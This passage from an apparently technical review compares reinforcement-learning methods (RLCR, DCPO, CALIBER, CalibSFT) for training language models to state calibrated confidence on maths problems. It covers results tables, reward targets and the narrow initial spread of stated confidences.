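| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 64.3% | 59.8% | 0.217 | 0.140 |
| Finlay and colleagues | Command R7B | 78.9% | 78.6% | 0.211 | 0.092 |
| Finlay and colleagues | North Mini Code, 30B | 83.3% | 82.6% | 0.162 | 0.029 |
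| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.315 | 0.145 |

RLCR was clearly less accurate than GRPO only for Qwen3-14B, where it did worse on all five tests. For Qwen3-8B, the size of the loss depends on the prompt given to the GRPO model. That model solved 60.4% of the problems with its usual prompt but 57.4% when Ma and colleagues also asked it for a confidence, a request RLCR always includes. When both models were asked for a confidence, RLCR did better than GRPO on MATH-500 and on both sets of AMC problems. It did worse on the two AIME sets, scoring 32.8% against GRPO's 40.0% on one and 24.1% against 28.3% on the other. Each of those gaps is fewer than three problems out of 30.

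If low confidence weakened the reward for right answers, one would expect a loss only on the hardest tests, as seen here, but the AIME sets are too small to establish this. Wang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with the same group size of eight and found no loss. They also ran DCPO, which was slightly less accurate than RLCR (64.7%), with a lower ECE (0.122) and a lower AUROC (0.782 against 0.824). The advantage of separate rewards seems to depend on training details that neither paper isolates.

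### Single outcomes and group averages

A single run's outcome is always 0 or 1, so it is a noisy signal on a problem the model solves 75% of the time, with a variance of 0.19. The average over a group of eight runs estimates the 75% much more precisely, with a variance of 0.02. But this average is the same for every run in the group, so the model can't learn from it to lower its confidence when a particular solution has gone wrong.

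Finlay and colleagues argue that the target should depend on when the model states its confidence. The group average suits confidence stated before reasoning, when the model has seen only the problem, while the single outcome suits confidence stated after answering, when the model can also consider its own solution. CALIBER trains both, using squared error against the matching target for each.

One of their examples shows the difference. A person catches flu, 196 people are infected after two rounds, and the question is how many people each infected person infects per round. The 7-billion-parameter model stated 80% confidence before reasoning. It then set up the equation $1 + x + x^2 = 196$, which leaves out the first person's infections in the second round, and found that no whole number fits. It answered 14 and stated 30% confidence. The correct equation is $(1+x)^2 = 196$, which gives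 13. High confidence was justified at first because the problem is easy, but not after the equation failed.

The main comparison used 1,000 held-out Big-Math problems. All the methods in the table reward correctness, and the evaluated confidence comes after the answer except where noted.

| Confidence and its target | 7B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | 30B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
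| No confidence reward | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| After answering, single outcome (RLCR) | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.753 | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| After answering, group average | 79.3% | 0.079 | 0.793 | 82.7% | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| After answering, half of each | 78.9% | 0.059 | 0.780 | 81.7% | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| Before reasoning only, group average | 80.1% | 0.070 | 0.681 | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.508 |
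| Both, with matching targets (CALIBER) | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE at both model sizes, though its lead was negligible at 30 billion parameters. At that size, the model trained to state its confidence only before reasoning had almost the same ECE, but its AUROC was close to 0.5 because its confidence was nearly constant. All the methods may look slightly better than they are, since the researchers chose which stage of training to report using the same 1,000 problems they used for evaluation.

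For the smaller model, training on the group average gave a higher AUROC than training on the single outcome, even for confidence after answering. This seems to go against the argument for matching targets, but the AUROCs pool runs from different problems, so they partly reflect differences in difficulty. The paper doesn't compare runs on the same problem, which would test whether a model trained on single outcomes learns to recognise its failures.

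The change in stated confidence before and after reasoning gives some indirect evidence. In the 7-billion-parameter CALIBER model, average confidence rose from 0.785 to 0.835 on right answers and fell from 0.626 to 0.545 on wrong ones. In the larger model, it fell from 0.936 to 0.868 on right answers and from 0.912 to 0.646 on wrong ones. The larger model's confidence before reasoning therefore barely distinguished the problems it would get right from those it would get wrong, and nearly all the useful information came with the solution. Some of that information may still be about the problem's difficulty, which becomes clearer as the model works.

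Those averages also show that the larger model was overconfident before reasoning. Its confidence at that stage averaged about 93%, while its accuracy was under 82%. The group-average target had not corrected this, and the paper's ECE figures for CALIBER cover only confidence after reasoning.

A more direct test swapped the two targets. This clearly hurt the larger model, raising its ECE from 0.022 to 0.087 and lowering its AUROC from 0.797 to 0.739. With the targets swapped, the smaller model had a marginally better ECE (0.024 against 0.028) and better accuracy (79.3% against 78.0%), but a lower AUROC. The case for matching is stronger on other kinds of question, where swapping raised ECE in all six comparisons. The paper describes a first stage of 400 steps for the swapped version, but the larger CALIBER model's first stage lasted 100, so the training schedules may differ too.

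Wang and colleagues work out the drawback of a mixed target like DCPO's, which is that it pulls the confidence for each run towards the problem's overall success rate. The average confidence stays unbiased if training uses a proper scoring rule, because the mixed target averages to the success rate over all runs on the problem. Suppose two thirds of the runs pass a check and are right 95% of the time, while the rest fail it and are right 35% of the time. The overall success rate is 75%. If the target gives equal weight to the run's own result and the group's success rate, and the group is large, the best predictions of the target are 85% for runs that pass and 55% for runs that fail. The model would therefore be underconfident about the runs that pass and overconfident about the rest.

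### A narrow range of confidences at the start

Even a good reward can act only on confidences the model states during training. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per mathematics training problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues call this initial distribution of stated confidence the confidence prior.

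They prove that the push towards or away from a given number is proportional to how often the model states it. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating value $i$, $u_i$ its expected reward, and $J$ the average reward, the gradient for that value's score $\eta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose a solution has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states its confidence as either 95% or 30%. If it states 30% only once in 50 times, the gradient towards 30% is 0.008, and there is an 85% chance that none of the runs in a group of eight will state 30%. If it states each value half the time, the gradient is 0.106, about 13 times as large.

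This result treats the rescaling in GRPO as fixed. When one run in a group states a rare confidence value and earns more than the others, dividing by the standard deviation gives it a large advantage, which should offset part of the problem. But experiments suggest the problem persists in practice. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC didn't improve, and the model kept choosing among a few confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

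Their remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace each stated confidence with the mixture of success rate and outcome. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1. The model learns to state the new confidence after both right and wrong answers, but it learns to imitate the reasoning only from responses with right answers.

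The next table averages eight mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B, including MATH-500, GSM8K and three years of AIME.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.332 | 0.344 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.173 | 0.142 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.144 | 0.145 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.128 | 0.086 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.782 | 0.147 | 0.122 |
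| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.851 | 0.128 | 0.104 |

Fine-tuning alone reached the same ECE as RLCR, but without RLCR's gain in accuracy. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. Starting from CalibSFT also improved AUROC, Brier score and ECE for the other four reinforcement learning methods in the study, although for three of them ECE ended no lower than after CalibSFT alone. On MinervaMath, DCPO's ECE fell from 0.291 to 0.088. A wider starting range of confidences might also help explain why Damani and colleagues' warm-up raised AUROC, but their 500 examples taught the model how to analyse its uncertainty and did not include numerical confidences.

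Finlay and colleagues had a related problem. Early in training, the confidence their models stated before reasoning collapsed to a handful of values. All the runs on a problem share the same group-average target, so if they also state nearly the same confidence, they earn nearly the same reward, and GRPO has little difference to learn from. The researchers therefore trained only this confidence at first, until the model used a wider range of values.

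### Confidence partway through the trace

None of these four studies tests confidence partway through a trace. In the methods of Damani, Ma and their colleagues, the model states its confidence once, after the answer. CALIBER adds a statement before the reasoning starts and leaves anything in between to future work. Wang and colleagues varied the token limit on AIME 2026, and at 10,000 tokens CalibSFT cut RLCR's ECE from 0.227 to 0.110. But they compared whole runs under different limits and did not follow confidence within one trace. Gai and colleagues' training cuts traces off partway, but it rewards a gradual rise in the probability of the correct answer, not accurate confidence.

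A model trained by any of these methods might still be badly calibrated if someone interrupted it halfway, since it has only stated its confidence at the start or the end. The squared-error reward could be extended to cover this. During training, the model would be interrupted at a random point, state the chance that its final answer will be right, and then continue the run. The reward would be based on how close the stated chance was to the result, so the model would score best on average by stating its true rate of success from that point.

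The training target for confidence could be the average result of several continuations from the point where a solution was cut off, rather than the result of just one. This would reduce noise without the drawback that group averages have after an answer, because all the continuations share the partial solution on which the model based its confidence.
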